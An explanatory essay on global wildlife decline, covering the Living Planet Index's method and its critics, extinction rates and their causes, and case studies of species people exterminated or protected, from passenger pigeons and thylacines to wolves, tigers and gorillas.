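Unlike rats and pigeons, most wild vertebrates cannot live on people's leftovers, and many have become scarcer as people took over their habitat or caught more of them. The best-known measure is the Living Planet Index, which covers mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculates it, and the conservation organisation WWF publishes it every two years. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, monitored populations shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, but about half of them were stable or growing.

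The index covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. Wang (2026), in *报告：全球野生动物种群规模52年间锐减73%*, gives the average fall as 85% in fresh water, 69% on land and 59% at sea. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* gives average falls of 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 80% in Africa. For the previous edition, Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, report much smaller falls in richer regions, with 39% in North America and 35% in Europe and Central Asia. People in those regions had cleared much of the forest and killed off many large animals long before 1970, when the index starts, so it leaves out those losses.

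### What an average fall of 73% means

*A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) lists the usual misreadings of the 73% figure. The figure does not mean that 73% of wild animals have been lost, that 73% of species are declining or that 73% of species have gone extinct.

A population here means one species in one monitored place, so the elephants of South Africa and those of Tanzania count separately. The index tracks how much each population has changed in proportion to its own starting size. Suppose there are only two populations:

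| | Start | End | End ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Population B | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 1,100 | 1,510 | 1.37 |

The total number of animals rises by 37%, but the index falls by 61% because it uses the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of 0.1 × 1.5, or about 0.39.

The index can also understate a loss. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) gives the example of black rhinos, whose numbers fell from 3,795 to 160 in Tanzania between 1980 and 2017 but rose from 30 to 50 in Botswana. The two countries together lost about 95% of their rhinos, but the geometric mean of the two populations fell by only 74%. For this reason Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, object to using the index to measure how many animals there are.

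The geometric mean suits populations because they grow and shrink by multiplication. If one population halves and another doubles, the changes cancel out, whereas an ordinary average would show a rise of 25%. But near-total losses in a few populations can lower the index sharply. If nine populations stay the same and a tenth loses 99% of its animals, the index falls by 37%.

Ritchie reports that 50% of the populations declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable. The average still fell a long way, partly because the declines tended to be larger than the increases and many of the declines were in groups that carry extra weight in the index.

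### How ZSL calculates the index

The researchers first estimate the ratio between each population's size in one year and its size the year before. They usually fit a smooth curve if they have six or more counts, and assume a steady rate of change between counts if they have fewer. They limit each yearly change to a tenfold rise or fall.

They then average the ratios in stages: across the populations of a species, across the species in a group such as birds, across the groups in a region, and across regions. Land, fresh water and sea each count for a third of the final average. They multiply one year's index by this average to get the next year's. An average fall of 2.5% a year over the 52 years from 1970 to 2022 leaves the index at 27% of its starting level, which is the headline 73% decline.

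Ecologists monitor birds and mammals far more than other vertebrates, and Europe and North America far more than the tropics. To correct for this, ZSL weights each group and region by its number of known species. Reptiles and amphibians make up 48% of the land vertebrate species in Central and South America, so they get 48% of the weight there, regardless of how many have been monitored.

*The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) found an average decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 with the weights and 20% without them. Land populations fell by 38% with the weights and rose by 15% without them. The unweighted index gives too much influence to birds and mammals, while the weighted one depends heavily on sparse data from the tropics.

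### Do a few populations drive the decline?

In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) asked whether the index reflected widespread losses or extreme losses in a few places. The version they studied covered 14,700 populations and had fallen by more than 50%. When they removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines (2.4% of the total), the index rose slightly. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations deepened the fall to 71%.

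Removing only the worst cases will raise any average, so Leung and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones. They applied it to 57 combinations of habitat, region and animal group. About 1% of populations showed extreme declines and 0.4% showed extreme increases, while the other 98.6% showed no overall trend. Some groups were still declining broadly, most clearly land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals in the Indo-Pacific. Four groups of reptiles and amphibians also showed strong declines, though with less certainty.

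Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, replied that the same method would fail to detect global warming or the trend in bird numbers across a continent. If so, the method gives weak evidence that typical populations have no trend. The reply does not affect the simpler finding that a few hundred populations can reverse the result.

Most of the extreme trends came from populations with few counts. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) showed why such populations could push the index down. Suppose a pond always has three newts. One pair of surveys finds three and then five, and another pair finds three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the geometric mean of the ratios, 5/3 and 1/3, is about 0.75, so the index falls by 25% although the number of newts hasn't changed. Leaving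 out populations with only two counts reduced the overall decline by about 14 percentage points.

Counts of zero cause another problem, because nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero. If a population has a zero in its record, ZSL adds 1% of the population's average size to every count. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros instead, the index ended at 52% of its 1970 level rather than 33%. However, some zeros reflect real local extinctions, and removing them hides those losses.

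Toszogyova and colleagues also found that removing four records of one common viper population changed the index's final result for Europe and northern Asia from a 17% fall to a 72% rise. The population was declining, and from 1974 to 1977 it supplied the region's only data on land reptiles and amphibians. This early decline had a lasting effect because each year's index is calculated by multiplying the previous year's. Removing the records changed the index for all the world's land vertebrates by only about 3 percentage points.

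### The index makers' defence

The ZSL team (McRae, Marconi and colleagues) replied in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* that the viper has not been in the published index since 2020, because they remove populations that have too much influence. They also found that the average decline was between 2.5% and 2.8% a year whether the index began in 1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000, so poor data from the 1970s cannot explain the trend.

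Their main objection is that the critics' corrections leave data mostly from places where wildlife has declined less. Removing zeros and sparse records eliminates 79% of the monitored land populations in Central and South America but only 18% of those in Europe and northern Asia. The corrections would also exclude evidence on 42 species of African birds of prey, for which researchers had compared counts taken 20 to 40 years apart.

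The defence is convincing on the viper and the 1970s, but either way of handling sparse records could bias the result, because the animals with the fewest counts may also be the ones in most trouble. Nobody has a complete count of the world's vertebrates to check the result against.

ZSL has kept its basic method, but it has excluded non-native species since 2024. According to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024), this exclusion explains much of the change from the 69% decline reported in the 2022 edition. Each edition also adds data that shift the whole trend line, so the change does not mean that wildlife fell by another four points in two years. The 2026 edition includes 38% more African species than the one before.

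ZSL also tests how much the result depends on particular kinds of data. In 2026, removing the most extreme 10% of populations reduced the average decline from 73% to 64%, and removing populations with less than ten years of data reduced it to 40%, according to Our World in Data. The index's downward direction is therefore much more certain than the size of the decline.

None of these critics claims that wildlife is doing well. Toszogyova and colleagues say a smaller decline in a corrected index does not necessarily mean the real situation is better. The data may miss some losses, because ecologists rarely survey a forest before it becomes a plantation or return afterwards to record what has gone. In the 2017 data, 63% of the land sites were in protected areas, about five times the share expected if ecologists chose sites at random. Ecologists also sometimes choose a species because it is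 already in trouble, which could bias the index the other way.

Leung and Hargreaves report in *All is not lost for biodiversity* that 17.5% of the groups they examined showed widespread decline. Even in largely stable groups, roughly 15% of populations seemed to be declining strongly.

### Threatened species and bird counts

Assessors for the Red List class a species as threatened with extinction if it meets any of several thresholds. A 30% fall in numbers within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, is usually enough, and so is a population of fewer than 1,000 adults.

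Amphibians have the largest share of threatened species among the main groups of land vertebrates, at 41%, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct*. The share is 38% for sharks and rays. For mammals it was a quarter in 2019, according to Common Dreams (2019), and has changed little since. For birds it is 11% (1,256 of 11,185 species), according to Particle.news' *IUCN Red List 2025 Shows Extinction Risk Rising, Arctic Seals Downgraded*.

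The Red List as a whole had 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620 in October 2025, NDTV reported. That is 28%, but it is not a fair estimate for all species, because assessors have covered some groups completely and others hardly at all.

Many more species are declining than are close to extinction. A common bird species can lose millions of birds without being in danger of extinction. About 61% of bird species have falling populations, up from 44% in 2016, according to Down To Earth's *Global warming, deforestation driving ice-dependent species towards extinction, IUCN warns*. Better information may explain part of that increase.

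In 2019 Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that North America had 2.9 billion fewer breeding birds than in 1970, a fall of 29%. They combined several surveys, including counts that volunteers have made along set routes every year since the 1960s. Grassland birds fell by more than half, while ducks and geese increased, partly because hunters had paid to protect wetlands. In the European Union, Fiona Burns and colleagues estimated in 2021 that bird numbers had fallen by 17% to 19% since 1980. House sparrows accounted for about 250 million of the lost birds.

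These surveys use consistent methods and estimate numbers of individuals, so they avoid many of the problems of the Living Planet Index, but they cover only birds in two well-studied regions. The total weight of wild mammals has also fallen by more than half since the 1850s. Together, these findings make a large decline in wild vertebrates hard to dispute, but they do not confirm a global figure of 73%.

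### How fast are species dying out?

Biologists compare recent extinctions with the background rate, the rate at which species died out before people had much effect. WWF says species are now disappearing at least 100 times as fast. The multiple depends heavily on which background rate researchers choose, because the fossil record allows only a rough estimate.

Estimates of how much faster than normal birds are dying out depend heavily on the background extinction rate used. More than 150 bird species have vanished since 1500, according to *Taking Stock of Biodiversity to Stem Its Rapid Decline* (2004). With about 11,000 species over 500 years, that is roughly 27 extinctions a year for every million species. In 2015 Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues used a background rate of 2, which would mean birds have died out about 14 times as fast as normal. The same year, Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues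 argued for a rate of about 0.1, which would make it 270 times as fast.

Ceballos and colleagues counted 477 vertebrate species lost since 1900, including some that survive only in captivity and others that are probably extinct. They would have expected nine at the background extinction rate they used. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction was under way, comparable to the five in the fossil record.

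John Wiens and Kristen Saban disputed in 2025 that a sixth mass extinction is under way. A mass extinction usually means the loss of at least three-quarters of species in a geologically short time, but fewer than 0.1% of known species are recorded as having gone extinct since 1500. Many of those species lived on islands, where rats, cats and other animals that people brought killed species that had no defence against them. Wiens and Saban also found that extinctions in several groups peaked about a century ago, so past losses on islands may be a poor guide to future losses on continents. They still regard the loss of species as a serious problem.

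Both sides can be right about what has happened so far. The 477 losses are about 1% of the species that Ceballos and colleagues considered, over little more than a century. At that pace, vertebrates would lose three-quarters of their species in about 13,000 years. That would be fast in geological terms, but only a small part of such a loss has happened yet. Whether the losses continue depends largely on the fate of species now threatened.

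The official count is also incomplete. The Red List did not declare the Christmas Island shrew extinct until 2025, although it was last seen in the 1980s. Assessors have examined fewer than a tenth of the roughly two million known species, and very few of the invertebrates. Robert Cowie and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 7.5% to 13% of all known species may have disappeared since 1500. They extrapolated from land snails, so their estimate depends on other invertebrates having fared similarly.

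### What causes the declines?

In a 2022 review, Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues ranked the main causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in land and sea use came first, especially the conversion of wild habitat to farmland. Direct exploitation, which includes hunting and fishing, came second overall but first at sea. Pollution came third, ahead of climate change and invasive species. The order of these last three depends on what researchers measure. Invasive species rank much higher among causes of past extinctions because of their effects on islands.

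In *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, Capdevila, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) examined 3,129 populations from the database behind the Living Planet Index. They compared how common each threat was with how fast populations changed when they faced that threat alone.

| Threat | Share of populations affected | Average change per year when acting alone |
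|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 31% | −0.9% |
| Habitat loss | 27% | −0.4% |
| Pollution | 7% | −1.8% |
| Climate change | 6% | −3.1% |
| Invasive species | 6% | −6.0% |
| Disease | 3% | −4.6% |

The yearly rates are very uncertain, and the 95% range for every threat in the table includes growth as well as decline. Exploitation and habitat loss matter most overall because they are common and often occur alongside other threats. In the model, removing exploitation improved the predicted trend of threatened populations by 82%, compared with 17% for habitat loss. No single change stopped the typical decline, but removing every threat did.

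These results probably understate the role of habitat loss. When people replace a forest with a plantation, most of its animals disappear without being recorded in the database, whereas fisheries scientists keep counting a fish stock as it shrinks. Habitat loss therefore remains the most likely leading cause of decline on land, even though exploitation ranks first in this sample.

Habitat loss is almost always a side effect of people pursuing something else. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a farmer who drains a marsh does it to gain a field, not to harm the frogs. The same is true of pollution and climate change, and of most invasive species and diseases that people have spread. Together, these make up about three-fifths of the threats that Capdevila and colleagues recorded.

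Hunters and fishers intend to kill animals, but they seldom want the population to shrink, since that would leave them less to catch later. Fish stocks still collapse when crews overfish because rivals would catch any fish they left. Fishing gear also drowns albatrosses, turtles and dolphins that nobody meant to catch. People try to cause a decline only when they want a species gone, as many livestock farmers have with wolves.

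People who use a species have some reason to stop before it disappears, though competition often prevents them. A farmer who drains a marsh has no such reason to spare the frogs, and may never notice they are gone.

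## Why were some wild species exterminated and others protected?

Most wild species decline as a side effect of other human activities, but people have made more deliberate choices about a few. They have killed some species for money or because they saw them as a threat, and have spent money and sometimes given their lives to protect others. European governments once paid hunters for dead wolves, but now protect wolves and pay farmers for the sheep they kill.

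### The passenger pigeon and the thylacine

In the early nineteenth century, the passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America, with a population usually estimated at 3 to 5 billion. It nested in colonies so large that hawks and foxes could eat only a small share of the eggs and chicks. One colony in Wisconsin in 1871 covered about 2,200 square kilometres. The size of the colonies no longer protected the birds once hunters had the telegraph and the railway. News of a nesting reached professional hunters within days, and trains carried barrels of dead birds to the cities. Hunters netted the adults and knocked the fat chicks out of their nests. A pair usually raised only one chick at a time.

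Nobody wanted the passenger pigeon to die out. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate concluded that the bird was too prolific to need protection. As the flocks shrank, hunters kept competing for the remaining birds, as fishing crews do when they overfish. Loggers were also clearing the forests whose nuts fed the pigeons. The last reliable records of wild birds date from around 1900, and the last captive one, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

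The thylacine was a striped marsupial predator the size of a large dog, and by the time Europeans arrived it lived only in Tasmania. Settlers blamed it for killing sheep. A wool company offered bounties from 1830, and in 1886 the colony's House of Assembly voted 12 to 11 to pay bounties from public funds. The government paid 2,184 of them between 1888 and 1909, at £1 for an adult. Dogs, habitat loss and perhaps disease also reduced the population. Tasmania protected the thylacine on 10 July 1936, and the last known one died in Hobart's zoo 59 days later.

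The evidence that thylacines killed many sheep was weak. The historian Robert Paddle argues that farmers blamed them for sheep lost to dogs, thieves and poor management. In 2011 Marie Attard and colleagues modelled the thylacine's skull and found its jaws poorly suited to killing animals as large as adult sheep. Thylacines probably took some sheep, but Tasmanians paid to exterminate them without checking whether they did as much damage as people believed.

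### Suppressing the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living mammals. The female lays her eggs at the edge of a wound, often the navel of a newborn calf, and an infested animal can die within two weeks. Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture found a way to curb the fly's breeding by sterilising males with radiation. Most females mate only once, so most that mate with a sterile male leave no young.

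Suppose an area has 1,000 wild males and 1,000 wild females, and the population would normally grow fivefold each generation. If workers release 10,000 sterile males, only one female in eleven mates with a fertile male, and the next generation has about 455 wild males. If workers then release another 10,000, sterile males outnumber wild ones by 22 to 1. The following generation has about 99 wild males, and with another release the one after that has about 5. Unlike poison used on rats, sterile males work better as their target becomes scarcer. In practice, sterile males compete less well for mates than wild ones, so programmes need to release more of them.

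The United States declared itself free of the New World screwworm fly in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm*. Later programmes pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and regular releases of sterile flies then held it at the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia. It spread past the gap in 2023 and reached southern Mexico in late 2024. On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed a case in a calf in Zavala County, Texas. Confirmed US cases rose to 37 by 28 July and to 128 by 12 November, in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*).

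Trucks in Texas spread about 250,000 sterile screwworm flies per load, and crews aim for at least ten sterile flies for every fertile one, according to the Lamb County Leader-News' *Texas utilizing sterile flies to combat NWS spread*. The USDA has bred a strain that produces only males, which it expects to double the supply of sterile flies. By the end of October 2026, the agency had reopened three border ports to Mexican cattle, and a fourth was due to open on 30 November (USDA, 2026).

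Hardly anyone defends the screwworm. The campaign has removed it from a region, but it still lives in South America and parts of the Caribbean. In 2025 Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues asked in *Science* whether people should ever use genetic engineering to make a species extinct. They thought it could be right only in very rare cases, and treated the screwworm as one of the stronger candidates because of the suffering it causes. If they are right, eliminating one species could improve the lives of many other animals, including wild deer.

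### Whales after the moratorium

Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century. Whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to keep the industry going, but for decades it let whalers kill whales faster than the whales could reproduce. In 1982 its members voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season.

By then, most countries had little to lose by ending whaling. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil, and too few large whales remained to support a big industry. The losses fell mainly on whaling crews and a few ports in Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union. Norway formally objected to the ban and still hunts minke whales, while Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

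Whale populations have recovered unevenly. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s and have since grown to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to a few hundred, and were estimated at only about 2,300 in 1998. North Atlantic right whales numbered about 380 in 2024, although whaling countries agreed to stop hunting them in 1935. The ban on hunting has not been enough to save them because ships hit them and fishing ropes entangle them.

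### Wolves return to Europe

Italy had about 100 wolves left in the 1970s, and most of western Europe had none. Italy then banned hunting them, and in 1992 the European Union adopted strict protection for them across most of its territory. Many families had also left hill farms for the cities, so forest, deer and boar returned, and wolves met fewer shepherds. Europe had at least 21,500 wolves by 2022, about 58% more than a decade earlier, according to a veterinary study of Italian wolves, *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*.

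Wolves kill more than 10,000 sheep a year in France, according to *Europeans support large carnivore recovery* (Chapron, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures* puts compensation for damage by wolves, bears and other large carnivores at about €28.5 million a year across Europe, or roughly six cents for each resident of the EU. The burden is uneven, since a sheep farmer in wolf country may also have to buy fences, keep guard dogs and spend nights with the flock.

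In June 2025 the EU moved the wolf to a weaker category of protection that permits regulated hunting. Each country must still keep its wolf population viable, but governments disagree about how many wolves that requires. Sweden chose a reference level of 220, which the European Commission questioned in November 2026 (Johansson, 2026, *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik*). That month the German state of Brandenburg allowed the shooting of up to ten "problem" wolves (Euronews, 2026, *Brandenburg legfeljebb tíz „problémás” farkas kilövését engedélyezi*). Weaker protection need not end the wolf's recovery, since wolves in Poland have multiplied despite always being in the weaker category.

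Chapron and colleagues surveyed 10,807 people in 23 EU countries before the change. In every country, more people supported the return of large carnivores than opposed it, and rural and urban residents mostly gave similar answers. In nearly all countries, the most common view was that wolf numbers should stay the same, but people also tended to oppose hunting. These wishes are hard to satisfy together, because a growing wolf population usually keeps growing until it runs out of room or people kill some wolves.

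### Tigers among people

Perhaps 100,000 tigers lived in Asia in 1900, though nobody counted them. About 3,200 remained in 2010, when the 13 countries that then had wild tigers set a goal of doubling the number by 2022. The Global Tiger Forum, an intergovernmental body, put the total at 5,574 in 2023. About two-thirds were in India, where the official estimate rose from 1,411 in 2006 to 3,682 in 2022. Some of this rise comes from better surveys, since researchers now place camera traps in more of the forest. But tigers have disappeared from Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, where hunters set snares in huge numbers.

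The recovery of India's tigers has been hard on the people who live near them. The authorities have moved about 25,000 families out of tiger reserves since the national programme began in 1973, and critics say many did not freely agree to go. Tigers also killed roughly 50 to 110 people a year in India between 2020 and 2024. Most victims were villagers working in fields or forests, whereas many of the people who are glad that tigers survive live in cities and will never encounter one.

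### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Kinship with the dominant species has not been enough to protect the other great apes. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and gorillas are the next closest, but mountain gorillas are the only great apes besides humans whose numbers are increasing, the primatologist Tara Stoinski told Bittel in *Incredibly rare mountain gorilla twins born in Virunga*.

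Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest where Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. The population in the larger patch, the Virunga volcanoes, fell to about 250 in 1981. The last complete count of both patches, from censuses in 2015 and 2018, was 1,063, and preliminary results from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). Most Virunga gorillas are habituated, meaning they are used to people. Guards follow each habituated group through the day, and vets remove snares and treat infections. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* compared these groups with others that had only conventional protection, such as patrols against poachers. Between 1967 and 2008, the habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, enough to double in about 17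 years, while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Guarding and medical care may not explain the whole difference, because the groups also live in different vegetation, which *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* suggests may affect their growth.

This protection has harmed many people. Armed groups operate in the region, and more than 200 rangers have died on duty in Virunga National Park, according to Mongabay's *Amid conflict and poaching tech helps boost mountain gorilla numbers* (2026). When Uganda made the Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, hunter-gatherers who had lived beside the gorillas for centuries. National Geographic's *Track mountain gorillas in Uganda with their protectors* describes them as bearing the "hidden cost of conservation". Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern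 Gorillas* (2026) reports that a 2026 assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature warned that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. Grauer's gorillas, a related subspecies in the eastern Congo, have declined by about 60% in about 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain.

Chimpanzees are far more numerous than mountain gorillas but are still declining. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) gives a current total of fewer than 460,000, compared with 1 to 2 million historically, and cites a forecast of a further fall of more than half over the next 75 years. The count is uncertain, and the David Shepherd Wildlife Foundation's *Threats to Chimpanzees* still uses an estimate of 170,000 to 300,000. The western subspecies lost about 80% of its population between 1990 and 2014, according to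 *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. People clear its forests for farms and mines, hunt it for meat and catch its young for the pet trade. National protected areas cover only 17% of its range, and guarding every group as closely as people guard mountain gorillas would cost far more than protecting the gorillas does.

Being closely related to humans at first harmed captive chimpanzees. In the 1950s the US Air Force began using young chimpanzees caught in Africa to test the effects of spaceflight. Medical researchers later infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV, because few other animals could catch these human infections. Some chimpanzees spent decades in laboratories, often in small cages and alone for long periods. An expert committee concluded in 2011 that most of this research was unnecessary. In 2015 the US government listed captive chimpanzees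 as endangered, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said it would retire the last 50 it had kept in reserve, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *NIH Announces End to Chimpanzee Research Program*.

Retirement took another decade. The Hastings Center's *Not-So-Golden Years for NIH's Retired Chimpanzees* reported that in 2019 the NIH decided to leave 44 chimpanzees at the Alamogordo laboratory site in New Mexico. The agency said each was either too frail to move or attached to a companion who was. It later reversed the decision, and Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps* says the last of them have now gone to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana. Two of the males, Al and Kamaka, were born in the wild but, as far as the sanctuary knows, had never lived with females in captivity (Michigan Public, 2025).

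Zoo chimpanzees have food and veterinary care, but many are overweight. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations* examined data on nearly 1,300 of them and classed 62% of females and 45% of males as overweight or obese.

### Why people protect some species

Usefulness can save a species if its members are worth more alive than dead. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 to see mountain gorillas, with 10% going to community projects and 5% to a compensation fund, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Too many gorillas?* (2021). Villagers who once feared gorillas now have a reason to protect them. Passenger pigeons were useful too, but they were worth money only when dead. Income from living animals can also stop suddenly. Tourism collapsed in 2020, and that June poachers in Uganda killed Rafiki, a well-known male gorilla.

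Animals often bring in money because people find them beautiful. The Howard G. Buffett Foundation's *Threatened Kingdom* (2023) credits the gorilla's success as an attraction to its charisma and its tolerance of curious people. Recordings of humpback song that became a bestseller in the 1970s helped make whales popular in countries that no longer hunted them. Large mammals and colourful birds benefit most from this kind of appeal, and few people have campaigned to protect animals such as worms.

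Chimpanzees' kinship with humans has protected them more in American laboratories than in African forests, where sparing them means giving up land or meat. The protection also weakens quickly for more distant relatives. American laboratories had stopped invasive research on chimpanzees by the early 2020s, but they were still using tens of thousands of monkeys a year.

Guilt helped to create the first gorilla reserve. Carl Akeley, an American taxidermist, shot gorillas for a New York museum in 1921 and wrote that he had struggled not to feel like a murderer. He then persuaded King Albert of Belgium to create a park for them in the Congo in 1925. But people usually feel guilty too late to save the animals they harmed. Australia, for example, holds its Threatened Species Day on the anniversary of the last thylacine's death.

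Rarity attracts attention and donations, but also buyers. Franck Courchamp and colleagues argued in 2006 that collectors pay more for an animal as it becomes scarcer, which can keep hunting profitable until none are left. Concern for rare animals also doesn't protect a species that is still common, as the passenger pigeon was in 1857.

A moral principle can in theory protect every species. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects ugly and useless animals as well as popular ones, and in 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year. The Act also excludes insect pests that officials judge to be an overwhelming risk to people. Still, it has protected hundreds of obscure species whose survival conflicted with smaller human interests. Whether a superior AI would have any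 of these motives is a separate question.

### When protection came

The figures below are rough, but most of these animals were already scarce when the law began to protect them.

| Animal | Protection from hunting | Number left at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic right whale | 1935 | Perhaps 100 |
| Thylacine | 1936 | One known, in a zoo |
| Antarctic blue whale | 1960s | Fewer than 1% of the original number |
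| Wolf in Italy | 1970s | About 100 |
| Tiger in India | 1972 | About 1,800, from perhaps 40,000 in 1900 |

A list of famous rescues exaggerates how often protection comes late, because it leaves out species that people protected early enough that they never needed rescue. The United States has protected hundreds of common birds from hunting and trade since 1918, four years after the last passenger pigeon died. Mountain gorillas had a reserve in 1925, decades before their lowest count. But early protection helps little if governments set it aside when they want the land. Despite the reserve, Rwanda took about 100 square kilometres of gorilla habitat in the late 1960s to grow pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide.

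Whether people protected a species depended as much on what they would lose by protecting it as on how rare it was. Most countries gave up whaling after whales had lost their commercial value, and wolves returned to hills that farmers were leaving. Once there were enough wolves to trouble farmers again, the EU weakened the wolves' protection. People who make real sacrifices to defend gorillas and tigers are exceptions, though the families evicted to protect these animals did not choose to make theirs.

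### Species and individual animals

Wildlife law mostly protects populations rather than individual animals. Under the EU's rules, a wolf population is in good condition if it can survive long term and has a stable range and enough habitat. A country can meet that standard even if hunters shoot some wolves every year. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years, mainly to save the rarer spotted owl. Someone who cares about species can see this as a reasonable trade, but a barred owl loses as much by dying as a spotted owl does.

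Some protections cover individual animals. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 generally forbids killing or harassing any seal or dolphin, even if its species is common. Chimp Haven looks after elderly chimpanzees that will never add to the wild population. Vets also treat individual gorillas, though saving one also helps its population of about a thousand survive.

### Does concern widen with wealth?

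On an optimistic reading, people care about more kinds of animals as they become richer and safer, because they no longer need to hunt for food or fear for their flocks, and they can afford parks and compensation. Much of the record fits this reading. Most of the protections in this section date from the last sixty years, when incomes were rising. Michael Manfredo and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2018 people in the western United States came to see wild animals less as resources and more as fellow members of a community. In India, Yadvendradev Jhala and colleagues reported in 2025 that tigers had spread into areas they shared with some 60 million people, and that they tended to be absent from areas with poverty or armed conflict.

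Wealth also increased the killing. Railways and growing cities created the market for pigeons, and industrial countries ran the whaling fleets. Rich countries now do much of their damage abroad. In 2025 Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove estimated that 24 developed countries, through their imports, had caused on average 15 times as much habitat loss for forest vertebrates abroad as at home. People in these countries can see wildlife returning nearby while the goods they buy contribute to its loss in other countries.

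The richest countries do not always do the most to protect wildlife. In 2017, Peter Lindsey and colleagues compared how much land and money countries devoted to large animals relative to their means, and Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania ranked near the top. Mongabay's *Africa’s monitored wildlife populations declined 80% since 1970, new report says* (2026) notes recoveries in Africa where people had kept up conservation for decades. Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca point out in *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union* that the EU pays for wildlife protection from Latin America to Liberia but weakened it for wolves at home.

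Wealth may lead many people to care about wild animals, but only weakly. In every country Chapron and colleagues surveyed except Portugal, most respondents said they would not contact a politician to support the return of large predators. Farmed animals have gained even less from rising incomes, because people usually buy more meat when they can afford it, and many who would be upset by a wolf's death eat chickens raised in crowded sheds.

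## What decides which fate a species gets, and is there a typical one?

How a species fares depends on more than sympathy. Seven conditions explain most of the differences between the animals described so far. The table shows the usual state of each condition in each role.

| Condition | Farmed | Working | Companion | Commensal | Displaced | Persecuted | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
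| Useful to people alive | Until slaughter | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Replaceable by something cheaper | Not so far | Often | Rarely | n/a | n/a | n/a | Rarely |
| Uses land or food that people want | People supply both | People supply both | People supply both | Mostly leftovers | Yes | Often | Often |
| Threatens people or property | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, mildly | Rarely | Yes, or people think so | Sometimes |
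| Breeds fast | Mostly | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly not |
| Tolerates people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Mixed |
| People are fond of it | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

Whether people keep an animal depends on its usefulness, and the horse's history shows that an animal can lose its usefulness when a cheaper substitute appears. For animals that nobody keeps, competition over land usually matters most. Breeding speed also affects whether a population can survive its losses. Rats damage property and few people like them, but they breed faster than people in cities can kill them. People's fondness for an animal has helped it most where protecting it required little sacrifice.

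It is easy to find a pattern in a dozen famous cases after the fact, but biologists have tested several of these conditions on many more species.

### Which traits predict extinction?

*Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* (Pavoine, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019) compared the Red List categories of 1,251 mammal species with 16 traits and conditions. A species heavier than average by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) scored 0.95 higher on the model's scale of extinction risk, and a species with a range one standard deviation larger scored 1.30 lower. Litter size made almost no difference.

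The result for range is partly circular, because assessors can list a species as threatened for having a small range. But the main findings held when Pavoine and colleagues counted only threatened species listed for falling numbers. *Geography of current and future global mammal extinction risk* gives rough thresholds. Risk is higher for mammals above about 8.6 kg, a little more than a fox weighs. It is low for species with ranges above 7.7 million square kilometres and rises steeply below about 1 million.

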